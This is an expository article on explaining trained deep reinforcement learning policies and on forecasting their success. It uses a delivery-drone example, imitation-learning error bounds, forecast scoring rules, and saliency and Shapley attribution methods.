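# Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies After Training, and Forecasting Whether They Will Succeed

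## Policies, explanations and competency

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and has produced agents that outplay human experts at some games. But a trained network does not come with an explanation of how it works. People deciding whether to use one face two different questions: why the agent behaves as it does, and whether it will succeed at the task they have in mind.

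Post-hoc explanation methods analyse an agent after training to explain why it acts as it does. Competency assessment estimates how likely the agent is to do a given job to a given standard under given conditions. An agent that seems to act for sensible reasons also seems likely to succeed, so it is easy to infer competency from an explanation. Whether that inference holds depends on distinctions that everyday words blur, so the terms need careful use.

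### A drone in the wind

The standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. For a small delivery drone that must reach a target across town in wind, the state is the drone's position, velocity and battery charge and the wind around it, and the actions might be different rotor thrusts. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Gusts are random, so the same thrust from the same spot can carry the drone to different places. The reward function assigns a number to each step, in this example −1 for every second in the air, +100 for reaching the target and −100 for a crash. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A drone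 without a wind gauge receives only part of the state, called an observation, and its task is then a partially observable MDP.

The policy is the rule that chooses the drone's actions based on what it observes. For each state, it gives either a single action, written π(s) = a, or a probability for each action, written π(a | s). A rollout is one run of the policy, in the real world or a simulator, from a starting state until the drone arrives, crashes or runs out of time. A trace records the rollout's states, actions and rewards in order, plus any internal quantities the engineers chose to log.

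The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The return is random because the wind is random, so learning algorithms try to maximise its expected value. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent only has learned estimates of these values, which can be wrong.

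In an example with invented numbers, the drone can fly straight through a gusty gap between two buildings in 40 seconds or go around in 70. One flight in ten through the gap crashes, about 20 seconds in. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, a successful flight through the gap returns 100 − 40 = 60 and a crash returns −100 − 20 = −120, so the value of entering the gap is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−120) = 42. The detour never fails and returns 100 − 70 = 30. A policy that maximises expected return will therefore take the gap and lose one parcel in ten, although a safe route exists. The policy has learned correctly, given that the designers set the reward for a crash at −100. If they had set it at −300, the value of entering the gap would be only 22 and the policy would take the detour. The figure of 42 combines speed and risk in proportions set by the reward function, so a customer cannot tell from it whether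 the parcel will arrive.

An agent can keep its value estimates in a table when there are few states. Q-learning updates such a table after each action by moving Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. However, no table can hold every combination of position, speed and wind. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that takes the state as input and computes the values, the action probabilities, or both. Training adjusts the network's weights, and the network can then respond to states that it never met in training. But its decisions are hard to interpret, because each one depends on very many weights at once, and hardly any weight corresponds on its own to something a person would name, such as a gust or a gap. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) observe in *IXDRL* that a deployed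 agent selects an action at each step, but nobody can retrieve from its model why it selected that action and not another.

### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cut-off, and reports that the field has no agreed way to classify them. Three distinctions still recur.

An intrinsic explanation comes from the policy itself, which its designers made readable. If the drone flies by a decision tree ("if the crosswind exceeds 8 metres per second and the altitude is below 20 metres, climb"), the tree is both the policy and its explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the policy unchanged. For example, the drone might fly by a neural network while engineers train a decision tree to imitate the network. This tree is a surrogate policy. Unlike the intrinsic tree, it raises a concern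 about fidelity, which is how closely the tree matches the network's behaviour.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the drone's climb at second 12, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. Explanation methods also differ in the access to the policy they need. Model-agnostic methods treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so they apply to any agent. Model-specific methods rely on features of a particular kind of network.

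SHAP, a popular technique, can give local or global explanations, depending on how many decisions it is applied to. It is an attribution method, meaning that it scores each input feature for its contribution to an output. The scores are based on the game theory idea of a fair share, where a player's share is what the team loses, on average over many possible teams, when that player leaves. Applied to one decision of the drone, SHAP might attribute most of the climb to the crosswind. Applied to every state of many flights, it shows which features matter to the policy in general. Saulières therefore lists SHAP as both a local and a global method.

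The survey classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. The counts in the table come from Saulières, and some papers appear in more than one row. The drone examples are illustrations.

| What is explained | How | Works | For the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Interpretable policy | 88 | A decision tree from wind and position to thrust |
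| Policy | Human-readable MDP | 49 | States regrouped as "in the gap" or "low battery" |
| Policy | Policy summary | 29 | A short reel of telling moments from many flights |
| Policy | Visual analysis | 10 | A map of how the network groups situations internally |
| Sequence | Counterfactual sequence | 6 | The same flight, replayed with the detour |
| Sequence | Important elements | 4 | The two seconds that decided the crash |
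| Sequence | Human-readable MDP | 3 | Commands rewritten as steps with conditions and effects |
| Action | Feature importance | 54 | Scores for crosswind, altitude and battery |
| Action | Expected outcomes | 31 | "Climbing now leads to calmer air" |

Not all of this work is post-hoc. Of the 88 interpretable policies, 54 are readable from the start and 34 are surrogates. Of the 49 works that make the MDP readable, 33 do so by design. About half the policy-level entries therefore concern building agents to be understood rather than explaining existing ones. Even among the methods that score features, 15 identify the important features using attention modules, which are part of the network itself.

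The table's middle category, sequences, has the fewest works, with 13. This makes it a little harder to learn about success from explanations, because success and failure, such as the drone arriving or crashing, are properties of a whole run rather than a single action. Saulières also finds that only 55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field compare their method with another as a means of explanation.

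Some methods for explaining a policy also forecast its outcomes. Four of the works on expected outcomes justify an action by the probability of reaching a certain state. In the 2019 approach of Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, as Saulières describes it, for each state the agent keeps a running estimate of its chance of reaching the goal and the number of steps this will take. It can then answer why it chose one action over another and how likely it is to reach the goal within eight steps. The second answer is an outcome forecast, but it is based on experience from training, so it is not guaranteed to hold under different conditions.

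### Competency and its standard

Forecasting success requires a definition of success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers a careful one based on competency, a term used in psychology and business for how well a person can do a job. For an artificial agent, the paper defines competency assessment as the degree to which the agent can achieve a desired set of outcomes or behaviours on a delegated task, where a competency standard specifies what is desired.

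Their definition has several parts, which the drone example illustrates. The agent is the drone's software, which consists of the policy and its models and data. The context is everything else that affects the task, including the hardware, the starting state, the wind, and conditions the designers did not anticipate, such as an overheating processor. Outcomes are whatever one chooses to measure, such as delivery time or damage to the parcel. The evaluator compares the outcomes with the standard, and may be a dispatcher, a city official or even the agent's own software.

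Whether a policy is competent depends on the standard for success. Suppose a hospital needs its parcel within 60 seconds. The policy that flies through the gap succeeds nine times in ten, and the one that takes the detour never does. Now suppose the customer can wait five minutes but cannot risk losing the parcel. The detour succeeds every time, and the gap still fails one time in ten. The policies, the wind and the town are the same in both cases, but the change in standard reverses which policy is more competent.

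Israelsen and colleagues also separate what an agent achieves, such as reaching the target in time, from how it achieves it, which includes whether the software plans well enough using a good enough model of the world. They want an assessment to cover both, and they build a framework of self-confidence indicators for that purpose.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, work with a leaner notion. For them competency is "our belief in its performance and the expected outcomes under given starting conditions". Their example is an autonomous aircraft that reports "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes". To get such numbers they simulate whole flights with a learned model of the environment and count how they end. A trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, gives the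 outcome, which may be plain success or failure, the time taken, or some goal along the way. What they are after can be written as a conditional probability:

Pr(the outcome meets the standard | policy, starting state, conditions).

These definitions differ because a degree of capability is a fact about the agent, whereas a belief depends on who holds it and can be mistaken. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived competency, and they point out that an agent's high confidence in itself is no evidence that the confidence is justified. An 80% forecast is trustworthy if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 in 100 of the flights given that forecast succeed.

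Timing matters as well. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) separates assessments made before a mission from those made during it, and warns that in a changing environment the earlier kind predicts poorly, since the wind may shift or the task may change after take-off. Monitoring the agent in flight has a weakness of its own. A monitor can register that the drone is wobbling without telling anyone whether the wobble will cost it the delivery. (Israelsen and colleagues also speak of "post hoc" assessment, by which they mean assessment after a task. In "post-hoc explanation" the phrase means after training.)

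### Explaining and forecasting as separate aims

Part of the impetus for this work came from the American military. In January 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). The aim was to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to their human partners. Jiangying Zhou, a programme manager at the agency, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in such conditions, and that it has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy, from fewer than 100 occasions. The example sensibly pairs a success rate with the amount of experience behind it, but both rates measure one component skill rather than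 the probability that the passenger gets home safely.

DARPA's *CAML* programme, now listed as complete, did not separate explanation from forecasting at the start. Its page lists several things that existing systems could not communicate, including their strategies, the factors that influence their actions, and their likelihood of success under specific conditions. The first two are matters for explanation, and the third is a forecast.

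Acharya and colleagues write that explainability methods for deep reinforcement learning usually perform post-hoc analysis to explain observed behaviour, whereas their own work focuses on forecasting task outcomes. They draw this contrast in two sentences of a background section and do not argue for it at length. They also call explainability "linked to the assessment of competencies", and one of the three works they cite as examples of post-hoc analysis is an earlier paper of their own.

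Israelsen and colleagues draw the contrast more sharply, saying that methods for making decision-making algorithms explainable usually assume the agent can already do its assigned task, and so offer no way of judging whether it should have the task at all. Their competency assessment instead takes the decision-making process as given and evaluates whether it is good enough for the job, without trying to explain any particular action. Their account is not quite independent confirmation, since Nisar Ahmed is an author of both papers.

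Attribution methods and surrogate trees don't require a capable agent; one can compute either for a drone that crashes every time. The assumption of competence comes from how people use the results, when they ask for the reasons behind a decision and take its soundness for granted. Some explanations are designed to expose failings. Saulières describes 13 works on policy summaries that mainly aim to show a user a policy's strengths or weaknesses through a limited number of sequences. Israelsen and colleagues concede that explanations can often reveal something about competency. Critical states, in which the choice of action matters most to the expected return, may reveal bottlenecks that deserve attention. They add that this works only if the reward function is correctly specified and the policy covers the critical states, and they doubt that either condition usually holds in practice.

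Sequeira and Gervasio accept that testing an agent before deployment can provide statistics on its performance, but they argue that a fuller understanding of its competence includes its capabilities, its limitations and the conditions that affect them. They look for these in signals from inside the agent, such as its confidence in its choice of action. The drone example shows the problem with relying on statistics alone. A 90% success rate could mean 90% in all weather, or 99% on the four days in five that are calm and 54% on the fifth, which is windy. A dispatcher looking at a windy forecast would want to know which.

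A forecaster can accept that much, because the remedy is a separate forecast for each kind of weather. Sequeira and Gervasio also want to identify the elements of the task that drive the agent's behaviour, and the situations in which it needs more training or a human's guidance. A dispatcher could use a table of success rates by wind speed to decide when to keep the drone on the ground, but an engineer would need more information to work out why it fails in gusts. The drone might misjudge the wind, or it might judge the wind correctly and have a reward function that makes the gap worth the risk.

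## What theory says about inferring success from an explanation

A robot has 20 squares to cross in a corridor, and its policy is to move forward in every square. The floor is slippery, so each move independently fails with probability p, leaving the robot where it was. The robot succeeds if it reaches the far end within 20 moves. Every move must therefore work, so the probability of success is (1 − p)²⁰. This is about 82% on a dry floor with p = 0.01 and about 12% on a wet floor with p = 0.10. Because the policy is the same on both floors, any explanation of the policy alone is also the same.

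In symbols, an explanation is E = g(π, S), where π is the policy, S is the set of states in which someone examines it, and g is the method of explanation. The probability of success has more ingredients. A single run has probability

μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where μ gives the probabilities of the starting states and P is the transition function. Adding this up over all runs that meet the competency standard within the horizon T, the number of steps available, gives the probability of success. Only π appears in both expressions. A change to any of the other ingredients can change the probability of success and leave the explanation as it was:

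| Floor | Squares to cross | Moves allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 20 | 20 | 82% |
| Wet | 20 | 20 | 12% |
| Wet, with a start halfway along | 10 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| Wet, with a looser standard | 20 | 25 | 97% |
| Dry, with a corridor twice as long | 40 | 40 | 67% |

The roboticists Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich argue in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* that proficiency is always relative to a goal, an environment and a system configuration (the sensors, actuators and computing resources). They suggest calling an agent "proficient at" a goal when it achieves the goal with one configuration in one environment, and "proficient within" a range when it achieves the goal across several. By these definitions, the robot is fairly proficient at crossing the dry corridor but not proficient within a range of floors that includes the wet one.

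The formula E = g(π, S) is slightly idealised, because some explanations contain information about the environment. If the states in S come from traces of real runs, a trace from the wet floor will show the robot in the same square twice, and a reader could work out that it slips. But anyone who has those traces can also count how many of the runs succeeded. An explanation may also include the agent's value function, which is in effect a forecast for the training conditions. That forecast would be 0.82 from the starting square if the robot learned accurate values on the dry floor with an undiscounted reward of 1 for arriving in time. For some attribution methods, an impossibility theorem casts doubt even on inferences about what the policy itself would do if its inputs were slightly different.

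### Small disagreements over long runs

In the corridor, the explanation was exact. A surrogate policy is usually only approximate, and its fidelity is typically the percentage of steps on which it chooses the same action as the original. If a surrogate agrees with the policy on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, the chance of no disagreements in a 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For that chance to be 90%, the surrogate would have to agree on 99.95% of steps.

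The 13% depends heavily on the assumption that disagreements are independent. A disagreement rate of 1% means an average of two disagreements per 200-step run. If every run contains exactly two, no run is free of them. If they all fall in one run in a hundred, where the surrogate and the policy disagree at every step, 99% of runs are free of them. The fidelity score is 99% in both cases. Real disagreements probably cluster to some extent, since a tree that responds wrongly to a gust at one moment is likely to do so at the next, so the 13% is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual surrogate.

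*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that two policies' expected returns differ by at most R × q, where R is the range of possible total reward and q is the probability that the policies choose different actions at least once in a run. If both policies face the same random events, their runs are identical until they disagree, so the outcomes can differ only in runs that contain a disagreement. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the expected return is the probability of success, so the policies' success rates differ by at most q. If the policies agree at each step with 99% probability, independently of other steps, q is 87% for a 200-step run. A surrogate that succeeds in 95% of its runs then guarantees only that the original policy's success rate is between 8% and 100%.

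The gap may be far smaller than the bound allows, because many disagreements are harmless. If the drone passes a tree on the left and the surrogate passes it on the right, both still arrive. An average over steps gives this disagreement the same weight as one where the first climbs and the second hits a wall.

Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from demonstrations. Building a surrogate is imitation learning with the trained network as the expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) identified the basic difficulty, which is that the imitator's own actions determine which states it meets next. One mistake can take it to a state that never appeared in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. They showed that the resulting error bound grows with the square of the horizon.

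Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with its assumptions. Each step of the task has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. The imitator disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε (or at most ε), where the average runs over the states that the expert visits. Then

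J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because the imitator can first go wrong at any of T steps and can then be penalized on up to T further steps. For a 1% disagreement rate and 200 steps, T²ε is 400. The total penalty for a run can't exceed 200, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

A better proof could not remove the square without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In use, the program receives its own last prediction instead of the correct previous item. If its error rate is 1% when it receives the correct item, the formula they quote gives about 76 wrong predictions in a sequence of 200, whereas taking 1% of 200 would give two.

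The bound improves if the disagreement rate is low in the states that the imitator itself visits. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They then prove that

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

with ε now measured over the imitator's own states. The proof replaces the expert with the imitator one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u when the two disagree and nothing when they agree, and there are T replacements. If the expert can recover from any slip within a few steps, u is small. With u = 5, the extra cost over 200 steps is at most 10, compared with the useless 400. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the square comes back.

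An imitator must be trained on the states it visits to achieve a low ε on them. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the current imitator, gets the expert's action for each state visited, adds these examples to the training data, and trains again. If the loss function is bounded and strongly convex and each round has unlimited samples, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough to produce a policy that satisfies a bound of the second kind, plus a constant. Labeling so many states would be tedious for a human expert, but a trained network can do it with very little computation, so DAgger is more practical for building surrogates than for most imitation learning.

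Training on the expert's runs alone can also do better than the classic bound suggests. Foster and colleagues show that the square in that bound partly reflects how the imitator learns. They use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the imitator by log(1/p) for each expert action to which it gave probability p. For a deterministic expert and n demonstrated runs, the expert's expected return then exceeds the imitator's by at most 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the imitator chooses among. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 runs, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14 percentage points of success, whether a run lasts 20 steps or 2,000. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the horizon either.

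This result is encouraging for surrogates, but it assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own and that their number doesn't grow with the horizon. A small readable tree normally simplifies the network, so the network's original policy is not among the candidates. Foster and colleagues extend their analysis to such cases, but more demonstrations cannot remove the error caused by the simplification.

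These results count disagreements, which makes sense for discrete actions such as "left" and "right". But rotor thrust is continuous, and two policies will almost never choose exactly the same value. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that with continuous actions, the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations can grow exponentially with the horizon. This is true even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. In their proof, the demonstrations are consistent with two possible systems, each with its own expert. An imitator that copies the expert well will destabilise one of the two systems, and the demonstrations don't show which one it is in.

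That is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid it. The argument assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, and errors stay under control if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Policies that are not smooth, or that commit to several actions at once, can also avoid the worst case. In a simulation of their hard case, standard imitation did badly and committing to blocks of four or eight actions helped, but in the long run every learned policy did worse than no control input. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the theorem as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure is not enough, and turns to these other remedies. For surrogates, the theorem is a warning mainly about smooth formulas fitted to recorded flights. It does not cover decision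 trees, whose output jumps at each threshold, or cases where engineers know the dynamics from a good simulator.

### When a readable policy does permit a forecast

Anyone who has the exact policy and an adequate model of the environment can calculate the probability of success, because the two together determine the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Let h(s, k) be the probability of success from state s with k steps left. It equals 1 if s already meets the standard, and 0 if s doesn't and k is 0. Otherwise it is the average of h(s′, k − 1) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. Working backwards from k = 0 gives the exact forecast for every starting state. For the corridor, the calculation needs only the rule "move forward" and the value of p.

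Sometimes this leads to a proof. Suppose an engineer knows that the robot never slips more than five times in 25 moves. Since it needs 20 successful moves to cross the corridor, it is certain to cross within 25, and no number of test runs could establish this as firmly. The argument is easy because the policy fits in one line. Such an argument is much harder for a large network, which is one reason researchers extract decision trees from networks and verify those. The proof then holds for the tree, so it is useful only if the robot will run the tree, or if someone can bound the difference between the tree and the network.

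A policy doesn't have to be readable for us to forecast whether it will succeed, because we can simulate any policy that runs. Acharya and colleagues train a world model, which is a learned model of the environment, on random actions so that it can simulate runs under any policy. A readable policy does make exact calculation and proof easier.

Both routes rely on the model of the environment. If an engineer assumes p = 0.01 but the floor is wet, correct arithmetic will give 82% when the true figure is 12%. Gautam and colleagues call this a failure of model alignment, as distinct from a failure of goal alignment, where the rewards don't match what the user wants. They propose that an agent record what follows each of its actions and compare the frequencies with its model. If the robot slips ten times in its first 100 moves when its model predicts one slip, it can report that its model is probably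 wrong. This diagnosis explains the failure and improves the next forecast by identifying the number that needs correcting.

Philosophers have long disputed whether an explanation of an event must also be able to predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it, and that a prediction is the same deduction made before the event. They therefore considered an explanation incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction, such as the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Michael Scriven objected, as Kitcher summarises him, that people often accept explanations that they cannot turn into a deduction of the event. In his best-known counterexample, untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a disease of the brain, but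 most untreated patients never develop it, so the infection gives no grounds for predicting it. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, suggests treating explanation as a tool for generating new predictions, without defending the claim that the two share a structure. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, applies the distinction to statistics and finds that researchers often assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. An explanation of a policy, like the explanation of the car accident, gives only part of the cause. A prediction also needs the transition function and the starting conditions. With those added, Hempel and Oppenheim's account fits quite well, except that the result is usually a probability, and they restricted their analysis to laws without exceptions.

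### Standards for explanations and for forecasts

People judge explanations by their fidelity to the policy and by their usefulness, for example in helping an engineer find a fault. If a drone crashes on every flight, an accurate account of why is a good explanation, while a forecast of a 0% chance of success is perfect but doesn't explain the crashes. Scoring a forecast requires only the outcomes, and different scoring methods measure different things.

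The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

(1/N) Σ (fₙ − oₙ)²,

where fₙ is the forecast probability of success in run n, oₙ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and N is the number of runs. Lower is better. Suppose that 8 of 10 runs succeed. Someone who always forecasts 0.8 scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. Someone who always forecasts 1 is exactly right eight times and completely wrong twice, and scores 0.20. The more cautious forecaster wins, yet neither has given any indication of which two runs will fail.

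The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability of success is c, a forecast of f has an expected score of c(1 − c) + (f − c)², which is lowest when f = c. The c(1 − c) term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Because this term varies with c, scores are hard to compare across tasks. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.99 scores about 0.01, which is much better than the 0.16 above but takes no more skill.

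Checking calibration means grouping runs with similar forecasts and comparing each group's forecast with the share of its runs that succeeded. On the ten runs above, a constant forecast of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures in advance. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranked above every failure. The table compares four sets of forecasts for the same ten runs.

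| Forecasts | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every run | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 1 for every run | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the eight successes, 0.4 for the two failures | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.02 for the eight successes, 0.01 for the two failures | 0.77 | 1 |

The forecasts in the last row have perfect discrimination even though their probabilities are absurd, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A good ordering may be enough for deciding which flights a human should watch, but a hospital can't use it to check whether forecasts of 80% come true about 80% of the time.

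The delivery drone that succeeds on 99% of calm days and 54% of windy ones, with four days in five calm, shows that a forecast can be calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures. A forecast of 90% every day is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 99% on calm days and 54% on windy ones. But the constant forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.5, while the one that uses the weather has scores of about 0.058 and 0.90. An explanation that draws the dispatcher's attention to wind could produce this improvement. One can test whether a given explanation does so by comparing the scores of forecasts made by people with and without it.

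Knowing the right cause doesn't always improve the forecast. Shmueli points out that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one. Expected squared error has three parts: irreducible noise, the square of the model's bias, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, whereas a forecaster will accept some bias in exchange for less variance. Suppose another drone's true success rate is 90% on calm flights and 80% on windy ones, and its operator has records of 95 calm flights and only 5 windy ones. If she forecasts the next windy flight from the five windy records, her estimate is unbiased but very noisy, and her expected Brier score is 0.192. If she ignores the wind and pools all 100 flights, her forecast is on average nearly ten percentage points too high, but her expected score improves to 0.170. With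 a few dozen more windy flights on record, the model that includes the wind would forecast better than the pooled one.

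## Experiments that explain single decisions

The simplest experiment on a trained policy is to change part of what it observes and see how its output changes. If hiding the crosswind reading makes a drone stop climbing, the reading probably influenced the climb. The experimenter doesn't have to retrain the policy or, often, look inside it. Most explanations of single decisions come from such experiments, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenter changes and which output they measure.

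### Blurring part of the screen

Early work used Atari video games, where the network takes the screen image as input and outputs a joystick move. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) produced saliency maps for such agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. A saliency map is a copy of the image that highlights the regions that most affect the network's output.

Their method starts with one frame, I, and a location on it, (i, j). It mixes the frame with a blurred copy of itself, A:

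I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over the surrounding pixels. The result is blurry around (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square, as some earlier methods did with image regions, adds edges that the network may react to.

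The network then processes both versions of the frame, while the earlier frames in its memory stay the same. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the policy's output:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. If the scores for three actions go from 2, 1 and 0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 0.5, the saliency is ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 × 80 frame gives 256 values, which is enough for a map. These agents also estimate the value of each state, and the same procedure applied to that estimate gives a second map.

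One Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map was bright around its own paddle and not around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfit to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves that works because the opponent is fully predictable. In Ms. Pac-Man, where their agents played badly, the maps showed no response to the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero reward, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

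One developer whom Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* reported a similar experience. The developer had found from a saliency map that a model for the strategy game StarCraft II was focusing on useless background. Suspecting a misleading reward, the developer changed the algorithm, and the new version worked.

A forecaster could use findings like these because each suggests a condition under which the agent might fail. But none gives a probability, and the Pong diagnosis remains a conjecture until someone changes the opponent and measures how often the agent wins.

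Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they already knew the answer. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three games, and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random hints. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them, because they highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them. Those agents would presumably fail without the hints, but their scores do not show this. The experiment is the paper's best evidence that a saliency map can reveal something relevant to competency, though it was a favourable case because the researchers had planted a single crude flaw and knew where to look.

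### Changes that matter to the chosen action

The blur score counts any change in the output, including changes that do not affect the agent's choice. If a blur raises the raw scores of all three actions by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities do not change.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more selective measure called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It was tested mainly on chess, by removing a piece and recalculating the value Q of each move. SARFA is designed to give a piece a high score only if removing it makes the chosen move worse relative to the others (specificity). The score should also drop if the removal reshuffles the values of the other moves (relevance).

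The calculation turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b), and takes Δp, the fall in the chosen move's probability when the piece disappears. It then leaves out the chosen move, does the same for the remaining moves, and measures how far their distribution has shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when nothing has shifted. With K = 1/(1 + D), the score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

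S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this invented example, a position has three legal moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and the program plays the first. The table compares SARFA with an older measure by Iyer and colleagues, which is the fall in the chosen move's Q-value.

| Piece removed | New values of the three moves | Older measure | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −2, −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
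| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.46 |

Losing the queen hurts every move equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The older measure still ranks the queen first, while SARFA correctly gives it zero. The pawn is harder to judge, because removing it leaves the chosen move as good as before but makes another move better. Puri and colleagues regard such a piece as irrelevant, yet in this example their relevance term only lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.46. (The term can have a larger effect in a real position with dozens of legal moves.) It is also debatable whether the score should be low, since the program would have played the other move without the pawn, which makes the pawn part of the reason for its choice.

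To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues took 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered. SARFA separated marked from unmarked pieces with an AUROC of 0.92, better than both earlier measures. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a random irrelevant piece from each position. The program being explained was Stockfish, which finds its moves by search and was not a reinforcement learner. The test measures agreement with experts about the puzzle rather than fidelity to the program, so a method that picked out the pieces important to the puzzle would do well whatever the program had computed.

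Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square, and that some removals produce illegal positions. They remove only one piece at a time. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either may change nothing, so both can score zero even though the move would fail if both were gone.

### Sharing the credit between features

Shapley values avoid this last problem by considering features in every possible combination. Let F be the set of all n features, and let v(C) be the output of interest when only the features in the set C are available. The Shapley value of feature i is

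φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. An equivalent procedure is to reveal the features one at a time in a random order and note how much v changes when i appears, averaged over all orders. With two features this is the average of two differences, one for revealing i first and one for revealing it second.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with all of the following properties. The values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between having all the features and having none. The values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game. Interchangeable features get equal values, and a feature that never changes v gets zero.

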